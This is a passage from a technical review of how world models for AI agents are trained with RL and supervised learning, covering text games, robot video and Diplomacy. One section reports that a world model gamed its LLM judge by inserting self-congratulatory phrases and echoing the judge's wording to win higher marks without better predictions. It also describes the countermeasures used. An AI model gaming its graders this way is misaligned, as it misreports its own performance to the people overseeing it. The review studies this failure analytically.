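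The models did so badly on object-grasping tasks that Wu and colleagues left those tasks out of the evaluation. The models often showed a successful grasp even when the robot's hand was still some distance from the object. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the expert recordings, which contained no failed grasps. RL on the same recordings cannot correct this error, because the error does not lower the reward on any of them.

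### What the reward does to uncertain outcomes

One sample from the RL-trained video model beat the best of five from the original model. By 100 samples, the original model had overtaken it. Wu and colleagues compare this to the reversals in mathematics, but the cause may be different. Mathematics problems usually have one right answer, while the situations a world model predicts often have several possible outcomes, and a reward for matching the recorded outcome favours predicting the most likely one.

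Suppose a door opens on 60 per cent of pushes because of a lock that nobody can see. The ideal result of SFT is a model that predicts "open" 60 per cent of the time. Under exact match, though, always predicting "open" earns an average reward of 0.6, more than any mixture of the two answers. Wu and colleagues set the penalty for moving away from the starting model at β = 0.001. With that value, the ideal result of RL multiplies the odds of "open" over "shut" by

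exp((0.6 − 0.4) / 0.001) = e²⁰⁰

which makes "shut" vanish from the predictions. Real training stops long before this point, but it moves in that direction.

The best of 100 varied guesses will often be closer to the truth than the best of 100 similar ones, even if both models have learned equally much about the robot. The reversal therefore does not prove that RL destroyed knowledge, but it suggests that counting outcomes in an RL-trained model's samples is an unreliable way to estimate their probabilities. A planner that relies on how often a push fails would first have to compare those counts with real frequencies.

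### Better agents and better predictions

Yu and colleagues judged their method, Reinforcement World Model Learning (RWML), mainly by whether it makes a better agent. It has four steps:

1. The model attempts the training tasks, producing a log of its own actions and their results.
2. A filter removes most of the transitions that are easy to predict.
3. The model reasons about each remaining transition and predicts the next state.
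4. GRPO rewards predictions that are close in meaning to what really happened.

To measure closeness, a separate embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, E, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between a prediction and the true next state is

d = 1 − cos(E(prediction), E(true next state))

In ALFWorld, the reward is 1 if d is below 0.2 and 0 otherwise. Customers' replies in τ²-Bench are harder to predict, so the limit there is 0.4. Embeddings don't always reflect a wrong or missing field in structured data, so Yu and colleagues scored software tools' output by word overlap instead.

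The comparison between RWML and SFT used the same transitions for both methods, with a 7-billion-parameter model for ALFWorld and an 8-billion-parameter model for τ²-Bench. ALFWorld's out-of-distribution tasks take place in rooms that were not in training, but the agent uses the same verbs, such as "go to" and "open". The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | τ²-Bench |
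|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 6.8 | 31.9 |
| SFT on the transitions | 3.1 | 2.1 | 27.9 |
| RWML on the transitions | 34.4 | 29.2 | 38.8 |
| RL on task success only | 82.1 | 79.2 | 38.0 |
| RWML, then RL on task success | 86.7 | 90.1 | 43.7 |

RWML helped at least as much in new rooms as in familiar ones. When RL on task success followed, the advantage from RWML was 11 points in new rooms and 5 in familiar ones. What the model learned therefore carried over to rooms outside its log.

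The poor result for SFT is harder to interpret because the log contains no reasoning to imitate. SFT therefore trained the model to write its prediction straight after an empty reasoning section, which could easily damage an agent that needs to reason before it acts. The damage was not permanent, since an agent trained with RL on task success after SFT did about as well as one that had skipped SFT.

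Supervised prediction can also help an agent when training combines it with RL. Prime Intellect's *True Agents Model the World* (2026) describes training a model to program in Forth, a little-used language, through RL on task success. In some runs, SFT also trained the model to predict the output of its tools. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than with RL alone on harder Forth problems and at the word game Wordle, but worse on a set of general tool-use tasks when allowed up to 200 turns. Results also depended on the weight given to prediction. At one setting, a larger model's Forth scores began to collapse after about 50 steps. At a tenth of that weight, its scores stayed above those from RL alone for most of about 500 steps before dropping.

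An agent's success is only indirect evidence of its world model's accuracy, because an agent can improve for reasons unrelated to its predictions. Yu and colleagues also measured next-state accuracy on 512 new transitions per benchmark. Under the criterion used for the training reward, RWML raised accuracy from 16.8 to 76.2 per cent in ALFWorld and from 18.9 to 73.8 per cent in τ²-Bench. Two people then judged 100 predictions per model and benchmark without knowing which model had written them, and accepted only those that contained everything needed to solve the task. By this standard, accuracy rose from 11 to 67 per cent in ALFWorld and from 13 to 61 per cent in τ²-Bench.

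These are large gains, and the human judgements show that the model did more than satisfy the reward. But Yu and colleagues do not report separate scores for familiar and new rooms, or any prediction accuracy for the SFT model. The study shows that RL produced a better agent than this form of SFT, but not whether it also produced a better predictor.

In one example, an agent looking for a knife considers going to a countertop. The trained model predicts that the agent will find a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork there. The countertop actually holds two butter knives, two forks, a spoon and several other things, but no other kind of knife. The model has learned what countertops usually hold, which is useful for deciding where to search. This differs from knowing what happens to an object when someone heats or breaks it.

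### Ruling out simpler explanations

RWML might also have helped just by exposing the model to more text from the environment or by teaching it to format its output. To check this, Yu and colleagues trained another model on the same data but rewarded it only for well-formed answers. The average success rate in ALFWorld was 13.0 per cent with no training, 15.1 per cent with the format-only reward and 32.6 per cent with RWML. In τ²-Bench, the figures were 31.9, 32.2 and 38.8 per cent. Most of the gain therefore depended on rewarding the content of the prediction.

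*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) uses a stricter control than a format reward. It replaces the true next observation with a real observation from elsewhere in the training data, while keeping the prediction task and the scoring the same. The model still practises describing plausible states, which a format reward does not make it do, but the reward no longer carries information about what its action did. If an agent improves as much with the mismatched observations as with the true ones, the improvement cannot come from learning the environment.

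The actions in the log also affected the result. In ALFWorld, 43 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter model's actions were invalid, and training on its log without the filter for easy transitions cut success in familiar rooms to 3.1 per cent. A scripted log with no invalid actions gave 22.0 per cent without the filter and 26.5 per cent with it. However, the model's own log gave the best result once filtered, at 34.4 per cent. This may be because the model could learn the consequences of mistakes from its own log, whereas the scripted log contained only valid actions.

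### Rewards that a world model can game

An exact-match reward is hard to cheat but often too strict. Terminal output may contain timestamps and process numbers that no model could predict, so an exact comparison would reject even an excellent prediction. Developers can use another language model to judge the prediction instead, but then the world model may learn to make predictions that score well even when they are inaccurate.

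Yu and colleagues tried this with a 235-billion-parameter judge. Average success in ALFWorld was 32.6 per cent with the embedding reward, 14.5 per cent when the judge gave a pass or fail, and 3.6 per cent when it could give partial credit. They found that the judge sometimes gave high marks to predictions that showed no real understanding of what the action would do. The harm was smaller in τ²-Bench, where they trained a stronger model.

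Zuo and colleagues found that their model added self-congratulatory phrases to its predicted observations, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", or repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. The judge then gave it higher marks, although its predictions were no better. For a kicked door, the equivalent would be "the door responds correctly and all its properties are updated", which doesn't mention that the frame split.

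The training used three defences against cheating. First, some training examples came with a program that checked the prediction, and these checks supplied a tenth of the combined reward. Second, the judge's instructions required an exact match wherever the history fully determined the output, such as the contents of a file the agent had just written, so praise earned no reward in those cases. Third, the judge received only the predicted observation, not the model's reasoning. These measures make cheating harder, but most of the reward still comes from the judge, so higher scores from the judge do not by themselves show that the model has learned how an environment works.

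### From terminal commands to search results

This problem affects the most striking claim of transfer in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. The whole project drew on more than 10 million recorded interactions, and the full model is trained in three stages. The first continues ordinary pretraining on environment logs and on specialist text about subjects such as law and medicine. The second is SFT on 7,094 examples of reasoning about what an environment will do next. The third is RL, with a pool of 92,308 logged interactions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* says that pretraining "injects" knowledge, SFT "activates" it and RL "sharpens" it.

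Zuo and colleagues ran the third stage on terminal data alone to test whether RL transfers between domains. They started from an internal model that had received general SFT but no world-model training. After the RL, they tested its predictions for terminals and three other domains: software engineering, web search, and outside tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A judge scored the predictions out of 100 for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The last column gives scores from the paper's main comparison for a released Qwen model of the same size, also without world-model training.

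| Domain | Before RL | After terminal-only RL | Released model, no world-model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 32.8 | 47.0 | 46.1 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | 47.6 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 | 26.0 |
| MCP tools | 53.5 | 58.5 | 57.9 |

Zuo and colleagues conclude that RL strengthened the model's general knowledge of how environments respond to actions, how errors spread and how changes build up over several turns. They argue that format cannot explain the result, because terminal commands and MCP calls look very different. But scores would also rise in every domain if the model had learned to give the kind of answer the judge rates highly, one that is complete, of the right length and free of commentary.

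The speed of the gains in the other domains suggests that they came from better presentation rather than better tracking of the environment. They had appeared by the first test, within ten steps of the start of training. In a separate run of 440 steps across all domains, the scores for format and completeness made 90 per cent of their eventual gains within 90 steps, while those for consistency and realism took about 250. The comparison is imperfect because the longer run started from a model that had already had world-model training.

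If both evaluations used the same test items, terminal-only RL raised the internal model to roughly the released model's level on terminals and MCP tools. Some of the gain may therefore be a general ability to follow instructions that the internal model lacked. That cannot explain the result in software engineering, where the trained model scored 16 points higher than the released model.

Rule-based checks can help separate the two explanations, because being polite or well organised is not enough to pass them. Zuo and colleagues wrote programs to check whether a predicted observation followed special instructions, reproduced an error when an action should fail, and was consistent with earlier changes. They ran these checks only on models that had completed all three stages of training on all seven domains. The table shows how many points each of these models gained over its starting model.

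| Domain | 35 billion parameters: judge | Rules | 397 billion parameters: judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | +7.8 | +17.7 | +2.4 | +10.8 |
| Software engineering | +18.1 | +20.2 | +4.1 | +16.2 |
| MCP tools | +6.9 | +2.7 | −0.1 | +5.0 |
| Web search | +10.7 | +4.2 | +7.0 | −4.6 |

In terminals and software engineering, the gains are larger when scored by the rules than by the judge. For example, the smaller model's accuracy on software errors rose from 30 to 60 per cent. A model that had only learned to sound successful would have become worse at predicting failures. In web search, by contrast, the larger model's score rose by 7 points with the judge but fell by nearly 5 on the rules.

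The checks are not fully independent of the judge, since Zuo and colleagues kept only the checks that agreed with the judge's marks. They also cannot separate the effect of RL from that of the two earlier stages. Still, they make real transfer plausible from terminals to software engineering, which both involve running commands and editing files. The 11.8-point gain in web search probably comes more from presentation or from knowledge the model already had, because terminal logs contain little information about what a search engine will return. Running the same checks on the terminal-only model before training, after 10 steps and after 100 would largely settle how much of the gains comes from real transfer.

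### An agent platform absent from training

Zuo and colleagues also tested transfer to OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform for everyday computer work such as scheduling and sorting email. The world model's training included no OpenClaw data. The researchers used a small number of real OpenClaw sessions to write descriptions of starting states and tasks, then varied the descriptions to make about 4,000 simulated environments. An agent with 35 billion parameters practised in these environments while the 397-billion-parameter world model supplied the results of its actions.

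The agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval and from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench, two sets of real OpenClaw tasks. When a general Qwen model simulated the environment instead, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8. World-model training therefore produced a more useful simulator for an unseen platform. Many of the underlying actions were probably familiar, since the training domains included file operations, web browsing and tool calls. Zuo and colleagues did not report how accurately the world model predicted OpenClaw's responses.

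The simulator also depended on information about the particular environment, such as its starting state, which general knowledge of how tools work could not replace. In a related experiment with MCP tools, an agent gained almost nothing from practising in the default simulator, and its score on one benchmark, Tool Decathlon, slipped from 32.4 to 31.5. The score rose to 36.1 when the simulator had added instructions on how to behave, including instructions to produce deliberate errors and incomplete results.

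In a last experiment, Zuo and colleagues used the same model as both world model and agent. They trained their internal model with RL to predict single observations, without access to tools, and then tested it directly as an agent. Its score rose from 53.6 to 64.9 on Claw-Eval and from 39.8 to 49.4 on QwenClawBench. On terminal tasks, the share of its written predictions that came true rose from 69.9 to 78.3 per cent.

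This suggests that practice at prediction can help an agent on a new platform. However, the trained model again ended up close to the released Qwen model, which scored 65.4 and 47.9 without such practice. Zuo and colleagues also did not train a control model with RL on something else, such as mathematics, or with a reward only for format. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from learning about environments.

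### The closest tests of new actions

No published study appears to have tested an RL-trained world model on a type of action held out from training. Two experiments each come close in one respect.

Chen and colleagues tested H3-World on a forward movement combined with a diagonal camera movement. The model's gameplay training data included both movements, but only in other combinations. The generated video followed both parts of the command, in new gameplay scenes and in scenes unlike the game. But the demonstration covered only one new combination, and Chen and colleagues describe adapting the video generator without any RL. The result shows that a world model can combine familiar actions in a new way, but not whether RL would improve or worsen that ability.

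*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) compares RL with SFT on changes not seen in training, but the task is reasoning about programs: the model answers questions about what a piece of code would have produced under different conditions. After RL with GRPO, models of several sizes improved on program structures absent from training, including a new kind of loop, and on mathematical word problems in ordinary English. The gains from SFT did not carry over to these cases.

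That is encouraging for the general skill of working through an alternative, but the code specifies exactly how each input affects the result. A world model trained on keys and pushes has no such description of what a kick does, so even perfect reasoning could not determine whether the frame splits.

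## How world models behave on actions missing from their data

A world model trained on data that contains no kicks may predict that kicking a door leads to whatever usually happens to the door, almost as if the kick made no difference, or it may predict a better result than any real kick would produce. The first error makes the model useless for comparing actions, and the second leads a planner to choose kicks. Most of the evidence on both errors comes from models trained without RL to reproduce recorded outcomes. This evidence is still relevant to RLVR, because RLVR on the same data adds no evidence about actions missing from it.

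### Predictions that barely respond to the action

*Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (Subramanian, 2026) measured how far a small JEPA's prediction moves when the action changes. The tests of the residual correction used the same type of model. This one learned from 1,800 short episodes in which an actuator pushed a soft disk or bar around a two-dimensional simulator, with a new force and position sampled every three frames.

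Subramanian made two copies of the full simulator state, then ran the recorded command in one and a command from another episode in the other. Comparing the two runs shows the true effect of changing the action. Subramanian traced this effect from the simulated particles to the images, the encoded images and the model's predictions.

Much of the effect was too small to show in the images given to the model. The particles always moved differently, but typically by less than a thousandth of a pixel, and 41.5 per cent of the image pairs were identical after one step. No model could use the images to learn to tell those outcomes apart. Subramanian therefore took the forks where the images differed and concentrated on the top third by size of difference, which comprised 579 forks.

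Even on these forks, changing the action hardly changed the prediction. The median squared distance between the model's two predictions was 0.5 per cent of the squared distance between the two encoded outcomes in one training run and 2.2 per cent in another, or about 7 and 15 per cent in ordinary distance. The predictor responded much more to changes in the starting state. When Subramanian shifted the encoded starting state by as much as the action should have shifted the outcome, the squared change in the prediction was 190 times as large as the one caused by the action in the first run, and 53 times as large in the second.

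A model can get away with this because the usual training loss may hardly penalise it. If a model ignores the action and predicts the average outcome for each state, its extra squared error is

average over states of: variance, across the logged actions, of the expected outcome

This quantity is zero if the log always pairs a state with the same action. It is also tiny if the actions vary but their effects are small compared with the model's other errors, as they were here. In the first run, the squared effect of the action on a typical visible fork was about 0.0004, while the model's ordinary one-step error was about 0.076, so responding perfectly to the action would have removed well under 1 per cent of that error.

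Standard scores therefore did not reveal the problem. Subramanian trained four pairs of models, in which one model received the action as an input and the other did not. After ten steps, the model without the action was more accurate in two pairs. Giving a trained model the wrong action changed its error by at most 0.04 per cent.

The simulator exaggerates the problem because it damps motion heavily and its forces have little effect. Ignoring the action would increase a model's prediction error much more if the model had to predict camera images of a robot arm sweeping across the view. The test also measured only the size of the response, not its direction, so a larger response would not necessarily have been better.

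### Training on the difference an action makes

With robots, a common version of this failure is a convincing video in which the arm moves as commanded but the object does the wrong thing. A gripper that arrives a centimetre to one side may grasp a cube, miss it or push it away, and a model that has learned what usually happens may show a grasp every time. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) addresses this with an extra training objective called Action Effect Matching, or AFFECT. It works as follows:

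1. People operate a robot by remote control, handling objects freely without a set task, and a policy learns to imitate them.
2. The policy then runs the robot while software adds random noise to its commands and records the noise.
3. A video world model trains on the results in the usual way, with the noisy commands as its actions.
4. Every eighth training iteration, the model also generates videos from scratch, and an extra loss checks whether they vary with the noise in the same way as the recorded videos.

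The extra loss is

L = Σ ( average of [ g_i × (φ_j(recorded video) − φ_j(generated video)) ] / s_ij )²

Here g_i is a simple feature of the noise, such as its total over the sequence, with its expected value subtracted, and φ_j is a simple feature of the video, such as the average change in one channel of its encoding. The quantity s_ij puts the pairs of features on a common scale, and the sum runs over all pairs.

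For example, suppose the noise makes a push 1 cm longer or 1 cm shorter with equal probability, and the video feature is the block's final position in centimetres.

| Videos | Longer push | Shorter push | Average position | Average of noise × position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 12 | 8 | 10 | +2 |
| Model ignores the action | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Model responds in the wrong direction | 8 | 12 | 10 | −2 |
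| Right response, block always 1 cm too far | 13 | 9 | 11 | +2 |

Before scaling, the penalty is 4 for the model that ignores the action, 16 for the one that responds in the opposite direction and zero for the last one. The last model's error is constant, so the penalty doesn't detect it and the ordinary loss has to correct it. Comparing average positions would not have revealed either of the first two failures.

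The method doesn't require matched forks, because the noise is random and therefore independent of a block's hidden mass or friction. The link between noise and outcome across many recordings can therefore be used to estimate interventional effects, but not counterfactual ones. The loss also differs from the reward that Wu and colleagues used for text games, which gave extra weight to properties that changed. A model could earn that reward by correctly predicting an object's fall without understanding the robot's action, since the object falls whatever the robot does.

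*Learning What Actions Change* tested the objective on two video models, DreamDojo and Cosmos3, with one simulated robot and two real ones. The table shows the correlation between robot policies' success rates inside the world model and their success rates in the simulator or on the real robot.

| Robot | DreamDojo | DreamDojo with AFFECT | Cosmos3 | Cosmos3 with AFFECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR5e arm (simulated) | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
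| DROID arm (real) | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| ALOHA-2, two arms (real) | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Each model was trained on the same noisy recordings with and without the objective, so the gains cannot come from the data alone. However, the individual correlations are imprecise because the evaluation used only four policy checkpoints on two tasks for each robot, with 12 episodes each. If a correlation rests on eight pairs of success rates, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a value of 0.47 runs from about −0.35 to 0.88. The rise in all six correlations is better evidence that the objective helps than the size of any one rise.

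The objective also helped choose actions. On five simulated pick-and-place tasks, choosing at random from five policies' proposals succeeded 46.7 per cent of the time. Using DreamDojo to choose raised this to 60.0 per cent, and adding AFFECT raised it to 68.3 per cent.

All of this concerns small variations on actions in the log. The noise keeps the robot near what the original policy would do, and the tests did not hold out any type of action. AFFECT makes a model use the variation in its data, but it adds no information about movements the robot never made.

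### Why a planner finds the overestimated actions

A planner searches for the action with the highest predicted value, which may be high because the action is good or because the model overestimates it. Errors on unfamiliar actions therefore matter more than they would if the planner encountered them only by accident.

A planner that picks the action with the highest predicted value tends to overestimate that action, and the overestimate grows as the planner compares more actions. Suppose every action is really worth 50 points, and the model's predictions are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 10 predictions will average about 65, and the highest of 100 about 75, although the chosen action is worth only 50.

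Searching is still worthwhile if some actions really are better than others. If the true values also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best-looking of 100 actions will appear to be about 35 points above average. Its true value will be only about 18 points above average, but searching still beats choosing at random on average.

The danger is greater when the model is less accurate for some actions than for others. Suppose again that all 100 actions are worth 50 points, but the model's errors are 2 points for 90 familiar actions and 20 points for 10 actions missing from the log. The highest prediction averages about 55 among the familiar actions and about 81 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner will therefore choose an unfamiliar action about 99 per cent of the time, although only a tenth of the candidates are unfamiliar. Neither the average error over all 100 actions nor a test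 on actions drawn from the log would reveal this.

### Plans that succeed only inside the model

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests both prediction and planning on actions that nobody had taken. It uses Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, then carry them out simultaneously. Given everyone's orders, the rules fully determine the next board position, so a program that applies the rules can show what different orders would have done.

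For each of 504 recorded turns, they replaced the orders of two players, one player at a time, and kept the other players' orders as recorded. The replacements were random legal orders, common orders, the recorded orders with one unit's order changed, or orders for every unit to stay put. Most are unlogged pairings, meaning familiar kinds of order in positions where the player did not give them.

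The language models predicted the board under the original orders and under the replacement orders, and Ni and colleagues compared the predicted difference between the two boards with the true difference. They ran the test with the other players' orders hidden and again with those orders in the prompt. In the table, "changes" is an F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missed changes. "False alarms" is how often the model predicted a difference when there was none. All figures are percentages.

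| Model | Changes, others' orders hidden | Changes, all orders given | False alarms, others' orders hidden | False alarms, all orders given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 44.0 | 73.0 | 51.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 44.3 | 77.3 | 59.6 | 29.4 |
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted only | 56.5 | 57.9 | 40.4 | 83.3 |

With the other orders hidden, the fine-tuned models overestimated the action's effect, predicting an average of about 5.5 changes when the true average was 3.9. They missed a real effect entirely in only about 6 per cent of cases. Ni and colleagues explain that a model that can't see the other players' orders has to guess them, and may guess differently for each of the two predictions. Part of the action's apparent effect then comes from the difference between the guesses. GPT-6-Sol also often gave different answers to the same prompt, which added to its false alarms.

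To test planning, Ni and colleagues had DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players, play one country for ten turns against copies of itself. A game counted as a success if the country ended with at least as many supply centres, the territories that players compete for, as it had at the start. DipNet succeeded in 65.0 per cent of 500 games played under the real rules. It then played inside a world model, and the researchers replayed its orders under the real rules against opponents that could respond to the true board.

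| World model | Success inside the model (%) | Same orders under the real rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, others' orders hidden | 82.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, all orders given | 55.8 | 50.8 |
| GPT-6-Sol, others' orders hidden | 83.6 | 39.8 |
| GPT-6-Sol, all orders given | 41.0 | 41.4 |

The gap between 82.8 and 41.2 per cent overstates the world model's error, because a fixed list of orders can't adapt when the opponents do something unexpected. Comparing 82.8 with 65.0 per cent is fairer, because DipNet could respond to the current board in both cases. By that comparison, the world model's estimate was about 18 points too high. DipNet had not searched for weaknesses in the model, so the overestimate was there before any selection.

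In a separate experiment, the agent sampled up to ten sets of orders on each turn in which units could move, and carried out the set with the best predicted board. When the model was given every player's orders, sampling more candidates gained the agent more supply centres, and a model trained on 320,000 transitions did nearly as well as choosing with the real rules. When the other players' orders were hidden, the same model brought almost no gain. As the number of candidates rose to 32, the predicted benefit of the chosen orders kept growing but the real benefit did not, much as in the example with 100 equal actions.

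### False successes in robot training

Reinforcement learning inside a world model is also a search, spread over many updates. If the model wrongly shows a task succeeding after some unusual movement, training makes that movement more common. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows examples from robot manipulation in which the generated video contains a successful grasp, but the same actions on the real robot miss the object. A classifier that detects success in the generated frames then rewards the policy for the false grasp. Wu and colleagues' video model also showed false grasps.

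*WoVR* doesn't assume that the model can be made accurate everywhere. It limits the harm in three ways:

- Some imagined runs start near a critical moment, such as just before contact, so fewer errors build up before the part that matters.
- Training ignores everything after the first imagined success, because false events often dominate the video from then on.
- After a first round of training, the improved policy collects new runs in the original environment, and the world model trains on those before a second round.

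On one set of simulated tasks, the policy's success rate rose from 61.5 per cent before this training to 81.5 per cent after it. Without the starts near critical moments, the rate reached 78.2 per cent. Without the new runs it reached only 71.0 per cent, so retraining the world model on them accounted for about half of the gain. This is probably because the improved policy takes actions that the old one did not, and training favoured those that the old world model rated highly. Some of the benefit may also come from having more data.

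On a real robot, the final policies picked up a banana in 28 of 30 attempts, up from 14, and a piece of bread in 27, up from 23. Training in a world model can evidently still be useful even when the model produces false successes.

How the policy uses the model matters too. Ni and colleagues trained a Diplomacy policy to copy DipNet's orders from successful games. Its success rate was 47.5 per cent with 1,000 real games, 54.0 with 2,000 real games and 53.5 with 1,000 real and 1,000 imagined games. The imagined games were nearly as useful as real ones, even though the model that generated them overestimated success. DipNet chose the moves and the new policy only copied them, so the training did not search for moves that the model overrated.

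### What more varied behaviour in the log does

The obvious remedy for missing actions is to record more kinds of behaviour. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this with language world models trained by SFT in text environments. Most of their logs came from a single agent, GPT-4o. They let various agents act inside the world model and replayed the actions in the real environment. For each agent, they divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agent's success rate when it acted in the real environment directly. A ratio of 1 means that the two success rates were equal.

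In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the ratio was 0.98 for GPT-4o but 0.71 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini solved 97 per cent of the games directly and 100 per cent inside the model, but only 69 per cent when the researchers replayed its actions. Li and colleagues attribute such failures to weaker agents straying from the behaviour in the log. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger agent, had a ratio of only 0.76.

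A test of wider coverage in SciWorld, a text environment for simple science experiments, compared two world models. One trained on 4,000 runs by GPT-4o, and the other trained on 1,000 runs by each of four agents. For GPT-4o-mini, whose runs were in neither training set, the ratio was 0.49 with the first model and 0.81 with the second. The average over four agents absent from both training sets rose from 0.83 to 0.91.

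This is weaker support for varied data than it appears. GPT-4o-mini rarely succeeds in SciWorld, so the jump in its ratio reflects a rise in replayed success from only 6.2 to 10.3 per cent. Averaged over the four new agents, replayed success barely changed, from 33.3 to 33.7 per cent. The ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.87 to 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the mixed log included Claude's own runs. The new agents succeeded 37.2 per cent of the time in reality, which the first model underestimated at 25.9 per cent and the model trained on the mixed log overestimated at 43.5 per cent. The second estimate is closer, but too much optimism in a model is worse for planning than too little.

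Training on several environments together gave clearer gains in one-step accuracy. With 1,000 runs from each environment, it usually produced better predictions than training on each alone, especially in TextWorld and a simulated shop. It made predictions worse for a collection of software tools, whose single-step format had little in common with the other environments. The test environments were all in the training mixture, so the experiment shows that what a model learns from one environment can help it in another it has trained on, but doesn't show that it can handle a new one.

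### Keeping the failures

Logs of skilled behaviour contain few failures, so a model trained on them will tend to predict success. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately kept the failures. The action is running a machine-learning program, and their world model reads the program and predicts what the terminal would show, including error messages and the final score. Of the 497,056 programs in the training data, 52 per cent crashed and 7 per cent ran out of time or were interrupted.

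The model has 4 billion parameters and was trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On 1,700 new programs, its predicted output matched the real output 77.9 per cent of the time, compared with 41.1 per cent for the best of the larger models that received only a prompt. Its accuracy was 87 per cent for programs that ran cleanly, 76 per cent for those that crashed and 46 per cent for those that timed out or were interrupted.

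These differences are not explained by how often each failure occurred in the data. Syntax errors made up only 8 per cent of the crashes in training, but the model identified every one in the test because the mistake is visible in the code. Running time is harder to work out from the code because it depends on the size of the data and the model. Keeping failures in the log lets a model learn what they look like, but it still needs enough information in its input to predict one. Ko and colleagues argue that a model trained only on clean runs would be least accurate on faulty programs. This is plausible, but measuring the benefit of including failures would require a comparison with such a model.

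The new programs also came from the same 17 tasks as the training programs. On three tasks left out of training, the trained model was 53.3 per cent accurate, against 42.1 per cent for the best prompted model. The model therefore learned something general about programs from the log, but much of its advantage depended on having trained on the same tasks.

### Detecting predictions that have gone wrong

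No log will cover every action, so it also helps to know when a prediction is unreliable. Ko and colleagues judged reliability by the probability their model gave its first output token, which indicates the type of error or that there is none. Predictions with a higher probability were more often right. Their search agent ran a program only when this probability was low, and otherwise relied on the prediction. This cut the time spent running programs by 30 to 40 per cent, with little change in the quality of the final solutions.

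As an exception, the agent always ran a program whose predicted score was the best so far, however confident the model was. This is a sensible protection against overestimates, because the best predicted scores are the most likely to be too high.

Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *SC3-Eval*, check generated robot videos in a different way. Their model can predict a video from a sequence of commands, and it can also do the reverse and estimate the commands from a video. After each short stretch of an imagined run, the system compares the commands that the policy gave with those it recovers from the generated frames:

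U = average distance between the given command and the recovered command

If U exceeds a threshold, the run stops, because the video no longer shows what the robot was told to do.

*SC3-Eval* tested seven robot policies on clearing a table and on a reversed version of the task, which swapped the objects' destinations and was absent from the training data. When the policies acted inside the world model, the correlation between imagined and real success was 0.98 on the familiar task and 0.87 on the reversed one. Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a video model without the check, scored 0.90 and 0.87. When *SC3-Eval*'s model instead received the commands from real runs, the correlation was 0.96 on both tasks, so the reversed task lowered the correlation mainly when the policies had to react to generated frames. These scores are for the full system, which is also trained to keep several camera views consistent,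 so they don't show how much stopping early contributed. The reversed task also used familiar movements, so it didn't test new actions.

A more basic limitation is that the check can miss errors in how objects behave. *Learning What Actions Change* points out that the robot's own motion may be enough to identify the command. In a false grasp, the arm moves exactly as commanded and only the object behaves wrongly, so the recovered command can match the original perfectly. The check should be good at catching a video that has drifted from its commands, but it may well pass the false successes that *WoVR* describes.

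### The earlier answer: pessimism

Researchers met the same problem in offline model-based RL, which trains a policy inside a model learned from a fixed log. As Tseng and colleagues recount, the usual answer was to estimate the model's uncertainty, often from the disagreement among several models trained on the same data, and to act cautiously where it was high. A method called MOReL ends an imagined run when uncertainty passes a threshold. Another, MOPO, lowers the reward:

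adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

In the example with 90 familiar and 10 unfamiliar actions, subtracting twice the typical error lowers the score of each familiar action by 4 points and each unfamiliar one by 40. The best familiar action then scores about 51 and the best unfamiliar one about 41, so the planner will usually choose a familiar action.

A planner that penalises uncertainty will also pass over unfamiliar actions that are better. That may be right for a robot that could break something, but it is wasteful when a failed trial does little harm. In one version of their search, Ko and colleagues instead gave a bonus to programs whose outcome was uncertain. In a controlled comparison, the bonus raised the average result from the 39th to the 45th percentile of human competitors. Favouring uncertain programs was reasonable there because a real run would follow and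 expose a bad choice.

Pessimism also depends on accurate uncertainty estimates for the actions on which the model is least reliable. If uncertainty is measured by disagreement among several models, the estimate will be too low when they all ignore the action, because they will all predict similar outcomes for a push and a kick.

### More data or a different objective

Subramanian's results show that varied data is not always enough. The log had a new force and position every three frames, but the model hardly used them because doing so would have reduced its training loss very little. The robot results are consistent with this, since DreamDojo and Cosmos3 were trained on deliberately varied actions and still tracked real success much better with AFFECT.

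An ablation in *Learning What Actions Change* allows a rough comparison of the two remedies. It measured Fréchet video distance (FVD), which is lower when generated videos are more like real ones.

| Cosmos3 training | A fifth of the data | All the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 405 | 284 |
| With AFFECT | 393 | 256 |

Five times as much data lowered the distance by 121 points under the ordinary loss, while the objective lowered it by 12 or 28, so data mattered far more for realistic video. But attractive videos that ignore the action can score well on this measure, and the experimenters did not repeat the comparison with real success rates in the ablation. The objective also helped more when there was more data, which makes sense because it can only teach the model about variation in the log. When the experimenters shuffled the noise between recordings, the distance rose to 460,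 so the benefit depended on matching each variation with its own outcome.

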